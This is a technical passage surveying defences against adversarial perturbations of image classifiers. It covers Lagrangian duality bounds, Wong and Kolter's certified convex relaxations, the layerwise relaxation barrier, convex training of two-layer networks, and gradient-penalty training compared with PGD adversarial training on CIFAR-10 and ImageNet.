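By weak duality, the average loss under any distribution $Q$ is at most $\lambda W_2(P,Q)^2$ plus the average of $\varphi_\lambda$ over the training set. A single trained network therefore has a bound for every radius, provided the suprema are computed exactly.

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2018) used the fact that these suprema are easy to find when the penalty weight $\lambda$ is large enough. If the loss gradient is $C$-Lipschitz in $\ell_2$, the loss has upward curvature of at most $C$, while the penalty $\lambda\|\delta\|_2^2$ has curvature $2\lambda$. For $\lambda>C/2$, the loss minus the penalty is strictly concave in $\delta$, so it has one peak and gradient ascent finds it. Finlay and Oberman's condition $\varepsilon<1/C$ for the penalty $\|\delta\|^2/(2\varepsilon)$ is equivalent, with $\lambda=1/(2\varepsilon)$.

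The function $\varphi_\lambda$ is a Moreau envelope turned upside down. The Moreau envelope of a function $f$ is a smoothed version of it,

$$\inf_u\Big\{f(u)+\frac{\|u-x\|_2^2}{2\mu}\Big\}$$

and $\varphi_\lambda$ is minus the envelope of $-L$ with $\mu=1/(2\lambda)$. When $\lambda>C/2$, it is differentiable, and its gradient at $x$ is the loss gradient at the attacked input $x+\hat\delta$. Setting the derivative in $\delta$ to zero gives an equation for the best perturbation:

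$$\hat\delta=\frac{\nabla L(x+\hat\delta)}{2\lambda}$$

If we start from $\delta=0$ and repeatedly substitute into the right-hand side, the iterates converge to $\hat\delta$, because each round shrinks the error by a factor of at least $2\lambda/C$. The first round gives $g/(2\lambda)$, the best perturbation according to the conjugate, so the conjugate penalty corresponds to stopping after one round.

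The price also controls how much is lost by stopping. Bounding the loss above and below by quadratics with curvature $\pm C$ gives

$$\frac{\|g\|_2^2}{4\lambda+2C}\;\le\;\varphi_\lambda(x)-L(x)\;\le\;\frac{\|g\|_2^2}{4\lambda-2C}$$

with the conjugate penalty $\|g\|_2^2/(4\lambda)$ in between. At $\lambda=10C$ the true gain is within about 5% of the penalty. At $\lambda=C$ it can be anywhere from two thirds of the penalty to twice the penalty. A linear model with squared loss attains the upper limit, which is the geometric series from the earlier section on exactness.

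However, a large $\lambda$ corresponds to a small shift. In the linearised problem $\lambda=G/(2r)$, so the condition $\lambda>C/2$ becomes $r<G/C$. If training reduces the gradients but not the curvature, the inner problem is easy over a smaller range of radii.

The theory again does not cover ReLU networks. In the one-pixel example at order 2, with a penalty coefficient of 500, leaving the pixel unchanged gives a gain of 0 and is a local maximum. Raising the pixel by 0.05 gives a gain of 1.5 and a penalty of 1.25, so the true supremum, net of the penalty, is 0.25. Gradient ascent from the clean image never moves, so a bound computed from its result would be too low.

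## Can conjugates give a guaranteed bound for a deep network?

Duality can give a guarantee about the worst case for a ReLU network if we apply it to the network's layers instead of to the linearised loss. Neither the conjugate penalty nor a gradient search gives such a guarantee. The method keeps the network nonlinear, encloses the behaviour of each ReLU unit in a convex set, and takes the dual of the resulting problem. Any feasible choice of the dual variables then gives a bound that holds for every attack within the budget.

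*Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) used this idea to train networks, and *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Metzen and colleagues, 2018) extended it to larger ones. Both papers work with margins, where the margin $m(x)$ against a wrong class is the score of the correct class minus the score of the wrong one. If every margin stays positive throughout the ball, no permitted perturbation causes a mistake, so it is enough to find a positive lower bound on the minimum of each margin.

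### Bounds on each unit

Write the network as

$$\hat z_{i+1}=W_iz_i+b_i,\qquad z_i=\max(\hat z_i,0)$$

where $z_1=x+\delta$ is the perturbed input, $\hat z_i$ holds the inputs to the units of layer $i$, and $z_i$ holds their outputs. The last layer has no ReLU, so $\hat z_K$ holds the class scores. The margin is $\langle c,\hat z_K\rangle$, where $c$ has a 1 for the correct class, a −1 for the wrong class and zeros elsewhere.

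The method first needs, for each unit, an interval $[\ell,u]$ that contains the unit's input under every permitted perturbation. In the first hidden layer this input is linear in $\delta$, so the conjugate of the budget gives the exact interval, which is the clean value plus or minus $\varepsilon$ times the dual norm of the unit's weights. A unit is always off if $u\le0$, always on if $\ell\ge0$, and undecided if $\ell<0<u$.

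The lower bound derived below applies to any linear function of a layer, not only to a margin. We can therefore compute the intervals for deeper layers one layer at a time, using the intervals from earlier layers to bound each unit's input and the negative of that input.

Interval arithmetic, which treats each unit's interval as independent of the others and passes the intervals forward, would take less computation, but its errors multiply. In a random network with four hidden layers of 100 units, the true range of one output was 1.81 to 1.85. Interval arithmetic gave −11.68 to 13.47, while Wong and Kolter found that their relaxation followed the true range closely.

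### The triangle relaxation

As the input to an undecided unit runs from $\ell$ to $u$, the pair $(\hat z,z)$ traces a bent line from $(\ell,0)$ through $(0,0)$ to $(u,u)$. The smallest convex set containing this line is the triangle with those three corners. Its top edge is

$$z=s(\hat z-\ell),\qquad s=\frac{u}{u-\ell}$$

Suppose the attacker can choose any point in the triangle, not just points on the bent line. This attacker can still do everything the real one can, so the minimum margin cannot rise. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget, finding that minimum is a linear programme. Solving one for every training image and every wrong class would be far too slow, but the dual gives a bound without a solver.

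### The conjugate of each layer

Give each equation $\hat z_{i+1}=W_iz_i+b_i$ a vector of dual variables $v_{i+1}$, and add $\langle v_{i+1},W_iz_i+b_i-\hat z_{i+1}\rangle$ to the margin. This changes nothing when the equation holds. If we then drop the equations, the minimum can only fall, and the problem splits into separate minimisations over the input and over each unit. Each of these is minus a conjugate. With $\hat v_i=W_i^\top v_{i+1}$ and $v_K=c$, the result is

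$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}m(x+\delta)\;\ge\;\langle\hat v_1,x\rangle+\sum_{i}\langle v_{i+1},b_i\rangle-\varepsilon\|\hat v_1\|_*-\sum_{\text{units}}I_S^*(v,-\hat v)$$

The norm comes from the conjugate of the budget. In the last sum, $S$ is the set of pairs $(\hat z,z)$ allowed to a unit. For an undecided unit this is the triangle, and a linear function on a triangle is largest at a corner, so

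$$I_S^*(v,-\hat v)=\max\{0,\;\ell v,\;u(v-\hat v)\}$$

The bent line has the same conjugate as the triangle, because the triangle is its convex hull. Once we dualise layer by layer, relaxing the bent line to the triangle therefore doesn't loosen the bound any further.

The inequality holds for every $v$, but some choices give tighter bounds. The conjugate is zero at $v=\hat v$ for a unit that is always on, and at $v=0$ for a unit that is always off. For an undecided unit, the conjugate is zero at any $v$ between 0 and $\hat v$ if $\hat v\ge0$. If $\hat v<0$, it is smallest at $v=s\hat v$, where it equals $|\ell||v|$.

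Wong and Kolter use $v=s\hat v$ for all undecided units, whatever the sign of $\hat v$. This makes the backward calculation linear, which speeds it up when there are many margins and units to bound. The corner formula shows that when $\hat v>0$, every slope up to 1 adds nothing to the conjugate, although Wong and Kolter describe $s$ as the largest such slope.

### The backward pass

The whole calculation now looks like backpropagation. It starts from $v_K=c$ and alternates between multiplying by $W_i^\top$ and applying

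$$v=\begin{cases}0&\text{if the unit is always off}\\ \hat v&\text{if it is always on}\\ s\,\hat v&\text{if it is undecided}\end{cases}$$

Ordinary backpropagation multiplies by 0 or 1 according to whether the unit is off or on at the clean input. Here an undecided unit gets a slope between 0 and 1 instead. The vector $\hat v_1$ that arrives at the input is therefore the gradient of the margin with altered slopes at the undecided units, and the guaranteed bound is

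$$\langle\hat v_1,x\rangle+\sum_i\langle v_{i+1},b_i\rangle-\varepsilon\|\hat v_1\|_*-\sum_{\text{undecided}}|\ell|\max(0,-v)$$

(Wong and Kolter write this with the opposite sign for $v$.) If a straight line replaces each undecided ReLU, the network's value at the clean input equals the sum of all the terms except the one with $\varepsilon$. The line lies above the ReLU if a larger output would lower the margin, and below it if a smaller output would. The resulting function is affine and never exceeds the margin inside the ball, and the conjugate of the budget gives its exact minimum there.

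The one-pixel loss $\max(0,50(\delta-0.02))$ shows the difference from the gradient penalty. At $\varepsilon=0.03$ the attacker can raise this loss by 0.5, but the gradient at the clean input is 0. The unit's input ranges from −2.5 to 0.5, so $s=1/6$ and the altered gradient is $50/6\approx8.3$. Multiplying this by $\varepsilon$ gives 0.25. The line is 0.25 above the true loss at the clean input, and adding the two gives an upper bound of 0.5, which equals the true maximum loss.

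### When the bound is exact

If no unit changes sign within the ball, the bound on a single margin is exact. The first layer's intervals are always exact, so none of its units is undecided. The second layer's inputs are then linear in $\delta$, so their intervals are exact too, and the same argument applies to each later layer. The bound therefore has no correction terms, $\hat v_1$ is the true gradient, and the bound equals $m(x)-\varepsilon\|\nabla m(x)\|_*$, the closed form for a single linear region. The one-pixel example shows that the bound can also be exact with an undecided unit.

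With two undecided units, the relaxation can fail even on a constant function. Suppose two hidden units both compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for $x$ in $[-1,3]$, and the margin is the first output minus the second. The true margin is always 0. The triangle's top edge is $0.75(x+1)$, so at $x=0$ the relaxation allows each output to be anything from 0 to 0.75. The relaxed attacker can then set the first output to 0 and the second to 0.75, which gives a margin of −0.75.

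The backward pass also gives −0.75. The ball has centre 1 and radius 2, and $\hat v=(1,-1)$ at the two units. Multiplying by $s=0.75$ gives $v=(0.75,-0.75)$. The contributions to $\hat v_1$ cancel, so the norm term is zero and the bound comes entirely from the correction for the second unit. Other slopes for the first unit give valid but worse bounds, such as −3 for a slope of 0 and −1 for a slope of 1.

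### Training on the bound

To train a network, Wong and Kolter compute a lower bound $J_k$ on the margin against each wrong class $k$ and put these bounds into the loss. For cross-entropy this gives

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\le\log\Big(1+\sum_{k\ne y}e^{-J_k}\Big)$$

Like the upper bound for linear models with several classes, this bound can overestimate the loss even when each $J_k$ is exact. The right-hand side is differentiable almost everywhere, so standard software can minimise it, but the problem is still not convex in the weights.

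Training on the bound also makes it tighter, because having fewer undecided units can lower the bound. In the network that Wong and Kolter trained on MNIST, about 90% of the units in the third layer were always off, and only a few were undecided. For an ordinarily trained network with the same architecture, the bound certified no test images at $\varepsilon=0.1$.

The main drawback was the amount of computation, because bounding every unit takes one pass for each input pixel and one for each undecided unit. The MNIST network took about five hours to train on one GPU, between a hundred and a thousand times as long as ordinary training.

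Wong and colleagues reduced this with random projections. The slowest step is computing the $\ell_1$ norm of $\hat v_1$ for thousands of different units. If $R$ is a random vector with independent standard Cauchy entries, then $\langle\hat v_1,R\rangle$ has a Cauchy distribution with scale $\|\hat v_1\|_1$, which is also the median of its absolute value. The median over a few dozen random vectors estimates the norm, and the same vectors can be used for all the units in a layer. An estimate gives no guarantee, but it is needed only in training, and the bound can be computed exactly at test time.

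They also derived the conjugate separately for each type of layer, so a designer can assemble the dual of a new architecture from its parts, much as automatic differentiation assembles a gradient. A linear layer's conjugate is exact, so all the looseness in the bound comes from the nonlinear layers. Skip connections, which carry one layer's output past the next few layers, run in the reverse direction in the dual network.

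### Certified errors in 2017 and 2018

The certified error is the share of test inputs for which the method can't prove that every permitted perturbation leaves the classification correct. It is an upper bound on the error any attack could cause. The table gives results for $\ell_\infty$ budgets. The first row is from Wong and Kolter, and the rest are from Wong and colleagues.

| Dataset | Budget | Network | Certified error | Clean error |
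|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | Small convolutional | 5.82% | 1.80% |
| MNIST | 0.1 | Large convolutional | 3.67% | 1.08% |
| MNIST | 0.1 | Cascade of small networks | 3.13% | 3.13% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | Small convolutional | 43.10% | 14.87% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Residual | 46.11% | 31.72% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Cascade of residual networks | 36.41% | 35.93% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Residual | 78.22% | 71.33% |
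| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Cascade of residual networks | 70.95% | 70.77% |

On MNIST at the smaller budget, the guaranteed bound was close to the error that attacks achieved. PGD caused 4.11% error on the network in the first row, so the network's true robust error lay between 4.11% and 5.82%. The only other guaranteed bound at the time was 35%, from concurrent work by Raghunathan and colleagues on a semidefinite relaxation of two-layer networks.

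On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, however, the residual network misclassified 71% of clean images, compared with under 13% for the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Getting a guarantee on 22% of the images meant losing most of the network's ordinary accuracy.

Wong and colleagues attribute part of this to the norm term, which shrinks the weights so strongly that many filters become zero. They use cascades to try to recover some of the loss. Each network in a cascade receives only the images that the earlier networks can't certify, both in training and at test time. This lowers the certified error but usually raises the clean error, as the table shows.

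### The limit on layerwise relaxations

Better dual variables tighten the bound, but only up to a limit. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed that many verification methods are ways of solving the same relaxation, some directly and others through its dual. They proved that for ReLU and many other activations, the best dual bound equals the optimum of the tightest layerwise relaxation. Taking the dual of the original nonconvex problem doesn't improve the bound, because its layerwise dual has the same optimum. This generalizes the observation that the bent line and the triangle have the same conjugate.

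To find out how much this limit matters in practice, they solved the relaxation exactly on a cluster of 1,000 machines, which took more than 22 CPU-years. The table shows three of their MNIST networks, each with two hidden layers of 100 units. PGD gives a lower bound on the true robust error. An exact solver gives the error itself, or a range if it reached its one-hour limit on some images. The last two columns are upper bounds on the error.

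| Training | Budget | PGD | Exact solver | Tightest layerwise relaxation | Wong and Kolter's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4% | 20.4–48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| PGD attacks | 0.1 | 15.9% | 16.3–34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| Certified bound | 0.1 | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

For the network trained on PGD attacks, solving the relaxation perfectly improved the upper bound by only 10 points and left it at least 27 points above the true error. The exact solver showed that the true error is at most 34.4%, so the gap isn't due to a weak attack. For the network trained on the certified bound, the gap was under 3 points. A layerwise certificate is therefore informative mainly for networks trained on a certified bound.

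Salman and colleagues point out that a loose bound can still be good for training. Interval bound propagation, the forward interval arithmetic described above, gives poor certificates for most networks, but in 2018 Gowal and colleagues tuned it carefully as a training objective and reached the best verified accuracy of the time.

Splitting the input range can overcome this limit. In the example of the two subtracted units, the relaxation lets the attacker give the units different outputs for the same input. If the range is split at 0, both units are off in one half and on in the other, so the bound is 0 on each half, which is exact. Branch-and-bound algorithms make such splits repeatedly, but their running time can grow exponentially with the number of undecided units.

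Another option is to relax each neuron over its whole input vector instead of the single sum $\hat z$. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) did this, and its fast algorithm certified more than any method subject to the limit could. This relaxation would not help with the two subtracted units, because each has only one input and the triangle is already as tight as possible for a single unit.

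### Certified training since then

By 2024, many training algorithms had been reported to improve on one another. *CTBENCH* (2024) retrained them with comparable schedules, tuned settings and the same verification method. Almost all did better than their published results, and the recent algorithms' advantage over the older ones shrank considerably. *CTBENCH* also found that certified networks had sparser activations and made many of the same mistakes. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) found that certified robustness can vary greatly with the random seed, which is another reason to be cautious about small differences.

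Recent work tries to combine certificates with the better accuracy of adversarial training. In both *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a certified network learns from an adversarially trained one. The second paper evaluates its networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet with α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines linear bounds like the one above with branch and bound. Certified accuracy measured this way depends on the verifier as well as the training, so part of any improvement over the 2018 figures may come from better verification.

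The networks used to test tighter relaxations are still small. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) uses a certified-trained MNIST network with 166,406 parameters, the same number as the small network Wong and colleagues used in 2018. Its certified-trained CIFAR-10 network has 416,506 parameters, about a tenth as many as the residual network of Wong and colleagues.

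Certificates for ImageNet come from other methods, particularly ones that add random noise to the input. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports certified accuracy of 32.7% on ImageNet at a radius of 1.5. Noise-based methods usually certify $\ell_2$ balls and give guarantees that hold with high probability, so this figure is not comparable with results for an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255.

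### Convex programmes for two-layer networks

The certified bound removes the search over perturbations, but the training problem is still non-convex in the weights. For a network with one hidden ReLU layer and a single output, the training problem has a convex reformulation, which Pilanci and Ergen (2020) found for ordinary training. *Practical Convex Formulation of Robust One-hidden-layer Neural Network Training* (Bai, Gautam and colleagues, 2021) extended it to adversarial training with the hinge and squared losses. *Efficient Global Optimization of Two-layer ReLU Networks* (Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) added binary cross-entropy.

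The reformulation relies on a hidden unit having only finitely many possible patterns of being on or off across the $n$ training points. For a fixed pattern, the unit's output at those points is linear in its weights. The convex programme has two weight vectors for each pattern, one for units that add to the output and one for units that subtract from it. Linear constraints make each vector produce its assigned pattern, and weight decay becomes a penalty on the vectors' $\ell_2$ norms. A conjugate also appears in the dual of this programme, but it is the conjugate of the loss as a function of the network's outputs, not of a perturbation cost.

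For adversarial training, the pattern has to survive every perturbation. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, a weight vector $v$ must satisfy

$$\langle v,x_k\rangle\ge\varepsilon\|v\|_1\quad\text{or}\quad\langle v,x_k\rangle\le-\varepsilon\|v\|_1$$

at each training point $x_k$, according to whether the pattern has the unit on or off there. The network output $f$ is then linear in the perturbation around every training point. With labels $\pm1$, the worst-case hinge loss is exactly

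$$\max\big(0,\;1-y_kf(x_k)+\varepsilon\|\nabla f(x_k)\|_1\big)$$

This is the formula for a linear model, with the network's gradient in place of the weights. The gradient is linear in the programme's variables, so the worst-case loss is convex in them.

For $\varepsilon=0$, the convex programme is exact if the loss is convex in the network's output, the programme includes every activation pattern, and the network has at least as many hidden units as the solution has nonzero vectors. Some solution has at most $n+1$ nonzero vectors. For $\varepsilon>0$, Bai and colleagues prove only that the programme's optimum is an upper bound on the best adversarial loss, including the weight penalty. The inner maximisation is still exact for the hinge loss and binary cross-entropy, so any gap arises only because the constraints exclude networks whose units switch on or off inside the perturbation ball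 around a training point. If some optimal robust network has no such units, there is no gap.

Including every pattern is rarely possible because the number of patterns can grow exponentially with the rank of the data matrix. Bai and colleagues therefore sample patterns at random, which can raise the optimum further. In a test of ordinary training with 40 points in two dimensions, the theoretical limit was 11,239 patterns, but using more than 128 barely reduced the loss. That setting is much easier than CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Training of Two-Layer Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization* (2024) extends the approach to polynomial activations, again for two-layer networks.

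## Does training on the penalty give the same network as training on attacks?

The conjugate penalty takes little enough computation that researchers can try it on much larger networks than they have used for certified bounds and convex programmes. The best evidence on how well it works comes from *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024), which trained an ImageNet classifier on a gradient penalty without attacking any training images. The classifier's robust accuracy came within 5 percentage points of that of an adversarially trained network, using about 63% of the computation. The same kind of penalty failed almost completely on a ReLU network, probably because of how training differentiates the penalty.

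### Double backpropagation

To train on the penalty, the software has to differentiate $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$ with respect to the weights, and $g$ is already a derivative. Double backpropagation takes four steps:

1. A forward pass computes the loss and stores the values of the hidden units.
2. A backward pass carries the derivative of the loss down to the pixels, which gives $g$.
3. The software computes the penalty from $g$ and adds it to the loss.
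4. It differentiates the sum with respect to the weights. Since $g$ came from a forward and a backward pass, this derivative has to go back through both.

Step 4 does not need the full matrix of second derivatives. If no entry of $g$ is zero, then

$$\nabla_\theta\|g\|_1=\nabla_\theta\,\langle s,\nabla_xL(\theta,x,y)\rangle,\qquad s=\mathrm{sign}(g)\ \text{held fixed}$$

The inner product is the slope of the loss along the FGSM direction, so training on the penalty makes the loss less steep in that direction.

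Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measure computation by counting forward and backward passes through the network. Ordinary training takes two passes per batch. Adversarial training with three PGD steps (PGD-3) takes eight, two for each step and two for the weight update. They count five for training on the penalty with double backpropagation. By the same count, FGSM training takes four, so the penalty takes less computation only than multi-step attacks.

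Penalising the loss gradient also takes much less computation than penalising the whole Jacobian of the class scores. Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, notes that the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian (the sum of its squared entries) needs one gradient penalty per class, or 1,000 on ImageNet. He found a way to cut the calculation by up to a third for piecewise linear activations.

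### The finite-difference shortcut

Finlay and Oberman avoid differentiating a gradient altogether. They compute $g$ once, treat its direction $d=g/\|g\|_2$ as a constant, and estimate the slope from two values of the loss:

$$\|g\|_2^2\approx\left(\frac{L(x+hd)-L(x)}{h}\right)^2$$

The right-hand side contains no derivatives, so ordinary backpropagation is enough. On their CIFAR-10 networks, this was roughly 50% faster than double backpropagation. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks they use $d=\mathrm{sign}(g)/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of input entries. The square then approximates $\|g\|_1^2/n$, so the penalty weight must be multiplied by $n$ to compensate.

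The step size $h$ sets how far from the image the method evaluates the loss. With the unsquared penalty $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$ and a step that reaches the FGSM point, the method reduces to FGSM training, as in the DataGrad framework of Ororbia and colleagues. As $h$ shrinks to zero, the method becomes double backpropagation. Finlay and Oberman used $h=0.01$, whereas a corner of the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 8/255 is 1.74 away from a CIFAR-10 image in Euclidean distance.

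### Why ReLU networks are awkward

For example, a network with a one-pixel input might have a hidden unit that adds 50 to the slope of the loss when it is on and nothing when it is off. The penalty is $50\varepsilon$ if the unit's input is positive and 0 if it is negative. As a function of the unit's bias, the penalty is constant on both sides of a jump, so its derivative is zero wherever it exists. The penalty's gradient therefore does not lower the bias, even when a slightly lower bias would turn the unit off and remove the penalty. An update that lowers the clean loss can also turn the unit on, and the gradient does not account for the resulting jump in the penalty.

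Adversarial training does not have this problem, because the loss of a ReLU network is continuous in the weights, and so is its maximum over the ball.

Etmann describes these jumps in general and argues that they matter little in practice, because training on batches eases the instability. A jump at one image in a batch of 500 moves the average penalty by only a 500th of the jump's height. But the gradient still misses the jumps, however large the batch. Suppose a small cut in the bias would turn the unit off for 1% of the images. The average penalty would fall by $0.01\times50\varepsilon$, yet double backpropagation gives a derivative of zero at every image, so the average derivative is also zero.

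Smooth activations such as GeLU and SiLU remove the jump. GeLU multiplies a unit's input $z$ by the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, and SiLU multiplies it by $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Both look like a ReLU with a rounded corner, so changing the bias changes the slope, and therefore the penalty, gradually.

A finite difference also smooths the jump, even in a ReLU network. With $d$ fixed, $L(x+hd)-L(x)$ is continuous in the weights, and it responds to a unit's bias whenever that unit's kink lies between $x$ and $x+hd$. But with a step as short as 0.01, this affects only units very close to their kinks.

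### Early results

Ross and Doshi-Velez revived double backpropagation as a defence, and other groups then tried variants, with mixed results. Finlay and Oberman wrote in 2019 that gradient penalties had not yet matched multi-step adversarial training.

Their own case for the penalty began with a robustness bound for each image. Let $\ell(x)$ be the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class, so that the classification is correct when $\ell(x)<0$. Let $\omega(\varepsilon)$ be the largest amount by which $\ell$ exceeds its linear approximation within distance $\varepsilon$ of any image. No perturbation within the budget causes a mistake at $x$ if

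$$-\ell(x)>\varepsilon\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_*+\omega(\varepsilon)$$

Suppose the correct class leads by 0.5, the gradient has dual norm 10 and the budget is 0.03. The bound then guarantees that the image is safe if $\omega$ is 0.1, but not if $\omega$ is 0.25. A gradient penalty directly reduces only the first term on the right.

In practice $\omega$ is unknown for a deep network. Finlay and Oberman estimated it by sampling and fitting an extreme-value distribution, so the resulting bound is a heuristic, not a certificate. For one of their networks, the upper bound on error under perturbations of size 2/255 was 19.4%, but attacks caused an error of 24.9%.

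The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for a ReLU network under $\ell_\infty$ attacks. The penalty is the squared $\ell_1$ norm, with the stronger of the two weights they tried, and adversarial training used seven steps.

| Training | Clean error | Error at 2/255 | Error at 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.4% | 70.8% | 98.9% | 2.1 |
| Gradient penalty | 9.0% | 18.5% | 58.7% | 5.2 |
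| Adversarial, budget 2/255 | 6.2% | 16.8% | 53.9% | 10.8 |
| Adversarial, budget 8/255 | 16.3% | 22.9% | 46.0% | 12.1 |

They call the penalty competitive and put the advantage of adversarial training at about 5%. That is fair for the network trained at 2/255. At 8/255, the network trained for that budget had an error rate 12.7 points lower, although it was also much worse on clean images.

Their networks did become more linear. With an $\ell_2$ penalty, the estimate of $\omega$ at distance 1 fell from 3.13 to 0.05, about the same as for adversarial training (0.06), even though the finite-difference step was a hundred times shorter. On ImageNet, the penalty raised the average $\ell_2$ distance to a misclassified image from 0.55 to 1.75 and the training time from 20 to 34 hours. They had no adversarially trained ImageNet network for comparison.

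### A transformer trained only on clean images

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used Swin-B, a vision transformer with smooth activations. They started from a pretrained network and trained it for 100 epochs on

$$0.8\,L(x)+1.2\,\varepsilon\|g\|_1,\qquad \varepsilon=\tfrac{4}{255}$$

The paper writes $\varepsilon/0.225$ because it takes the gradient with respect to pixel values already divided by 0.225. The adversarial baseline started from the same kind of checkpoint and used nearly the same recipe. The main difference was that training on the penalty used half the learning rate. The paper tested the networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, one of which needs no gradients.

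| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 |
| PGD-3 at 4/255 | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 |

The gap between the last two rows more than doubles each time the budget doubles, from 0.4 points to 1.2 and then 4.5, as one would expect if the linearisation error is responsible. But the adversarially trained network was trained only for a budget of 4/255, and one trained for a smaller budget might have done better at that budget.

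The penalty takes its form from the conjugate formula, but its weight was tuned and is larger than the formula prescribes. Dividing the objective by 0.8 gives $L(x)+1.5\,\varepsilon\|g\|_1$, which is the linearised objective for a budget of 6/255, although the target was 4/255. Weights of 0.6 and 1.4, which correspond to a budget of 9.3/255, raised robust accuracy to 52.48% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points. One possible reason for the extra weight is that the loss gradient gets larger along the attack, so the formula underestimates how much the loss will rise.

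The result does not look like gradient masking. Accuracy was about 54% under 100-step PGD, and the stronger and more varied AutoAttack lowered it by only another two or three points. Doubling the number of iterations in most of AutoAttack's attacks raised their success rate by 0.02 points. Attacks transferred from the adversarially trained network were less effective, leaving accuracy at 63.6%.

FGSM training takes slightly less compute than training on the penalty, but it led to catastrophic overfitting on the same transformer, even with a random start, while training on the penalty never did. At epoch 57, the FGSM-trained network had 52% accuracy under FGSM and 9.8% under 100-step PGD.

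In a smaller experiment on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the penalty reached 39.6% robust accuracy and 77.7% clean accuracy, while adversarial training reached 42.1% and 69.8%. This is weaker evidence because the paper's table lists the adversarial training budget as 4 instead of 8, which would have put adversarial training at a disadvantage if it isn't a misprint.

### Smooth activations make the difference

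To find out why earlier penalties had done worse, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues changed only the activations in a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. Replacing the ReLUs in a pretrained copy with GeLUs or SiLUs reduced its accuracy to zero, so they fine-tuned it for three epochs and did the same for the ReLU version. They then trained each version for 50 epochs, once with the penalty and once with PGD-3. In the penalty runs, the clean loss and the penalty had equal weights, as in the conjugate formula.

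| Activation | Penalty: clean | Penalty: robust | PGD-3: clean | PGD-3: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GeLU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Replacing ReLU with GeLU raised robust accuracy by 23 points under the penalty but only 1 point under adversarial training. The GeLU and SiLU rows are the fairest test of the formula, because in them the penalty had exactly the relative weight the formula prescribes. In both rows, training on the penalty came within 3 points of the robust accuracy of adversarial training and gave slightly better clean accuracy.

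The ReLU network failed to learn even the clean task, so its row shows a failure of optimisation at one penalty strength and doesn't prove that gradient penalties can't work in ReLU networks. Smooth networks collapsed in a similar way when trained with a non-adaptive optimiser or too high an initial learning rate. Finlay and Oberman had trained a usable ReLU network with finite differences, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had got good results from gradient penalties at a much smaller budget.

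### Evidence from 2026

The ImageNet result still seems to rest on one group's training runs. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial check on the trained network. It lists 79.1% clean accuracy and 53.1% under AutoAttack, on 1,000 images, for a Swin-B by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues that is presumably the penalty-trained one. The standard error with that sample size is about 1.6 points, so the AutoAttack figure agrees with the original 51.58%. This confirms the original evaluation but doesn't show that another group could train such a network.

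*Layer-wise Derivative Controlled Networks* (2026) uses a related method that penalises derivatives layer by layer, which avoids double backpropagation. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its robust accuracy under 10-step PGD was only 1.04 points higher than that of an undefended version. Evidently, a derivative penalty must target the right quantity at the right strength.

Adversarial training still leads on the main benchmark. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed the 30 ImageNet models on the RobustBench leaderboard at 4/255. The best had 62.12% robust accuracy and 78.80% clean accuracy, and the average robust accuracy was 46.69%. The leaderboard's newest entry dates from 2024, so it may be missing better networks.

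The leader is 10.5 points ahead of the penalty-trained Swin-B, but it is a larger network, Swin-L. Among the public adversarially trained networks that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested, Swin-L scored 59.56% and Swin-B 56.16%, so size may explain about 3 points of the difference. Training on the penalty also lowered Swin-B's clean accuracy by 6.4 points, compared with 7.0 for adversarial training. The 30 models in Bunzel's survey lost an average of 8.5 points relative to ordinary networks of the same architecture.

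### What equal first-order objectives imply

Let $A(\theta)$ be the average worst-case loss on the training set and $P(\theta)$ the average clean loss plus conjugate penalty. Let $e(\theta)=|A(\theta)-P(\theta)|$ be the average linearisation error, ignoring its sign. Suppose $\theta_A$ minimises $A$ and $\theta_P$ minimises $P$. Then

$$A(\theta_P)\le P(\theta_P)+e(\theta_P)\le P(\theta_A)+e(\theta_P)\le A(\theta_A)+e(\theta_A)+e(\theta_P)$$

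The network trained on the penalty is therefore nearly optimal against attacks if the linearisation error is small for both networks. Qin and colleagues found that adversarial training with a strong enough attack tends to make $e(\theta_A)$ small, but nothing in the penalty makes $e(\theta_P)$ small. The two objectives agree to first order in $\varepsilon$ at every fixed $\theta$, but training may choose a $\theta$ where the remaining terms are large.

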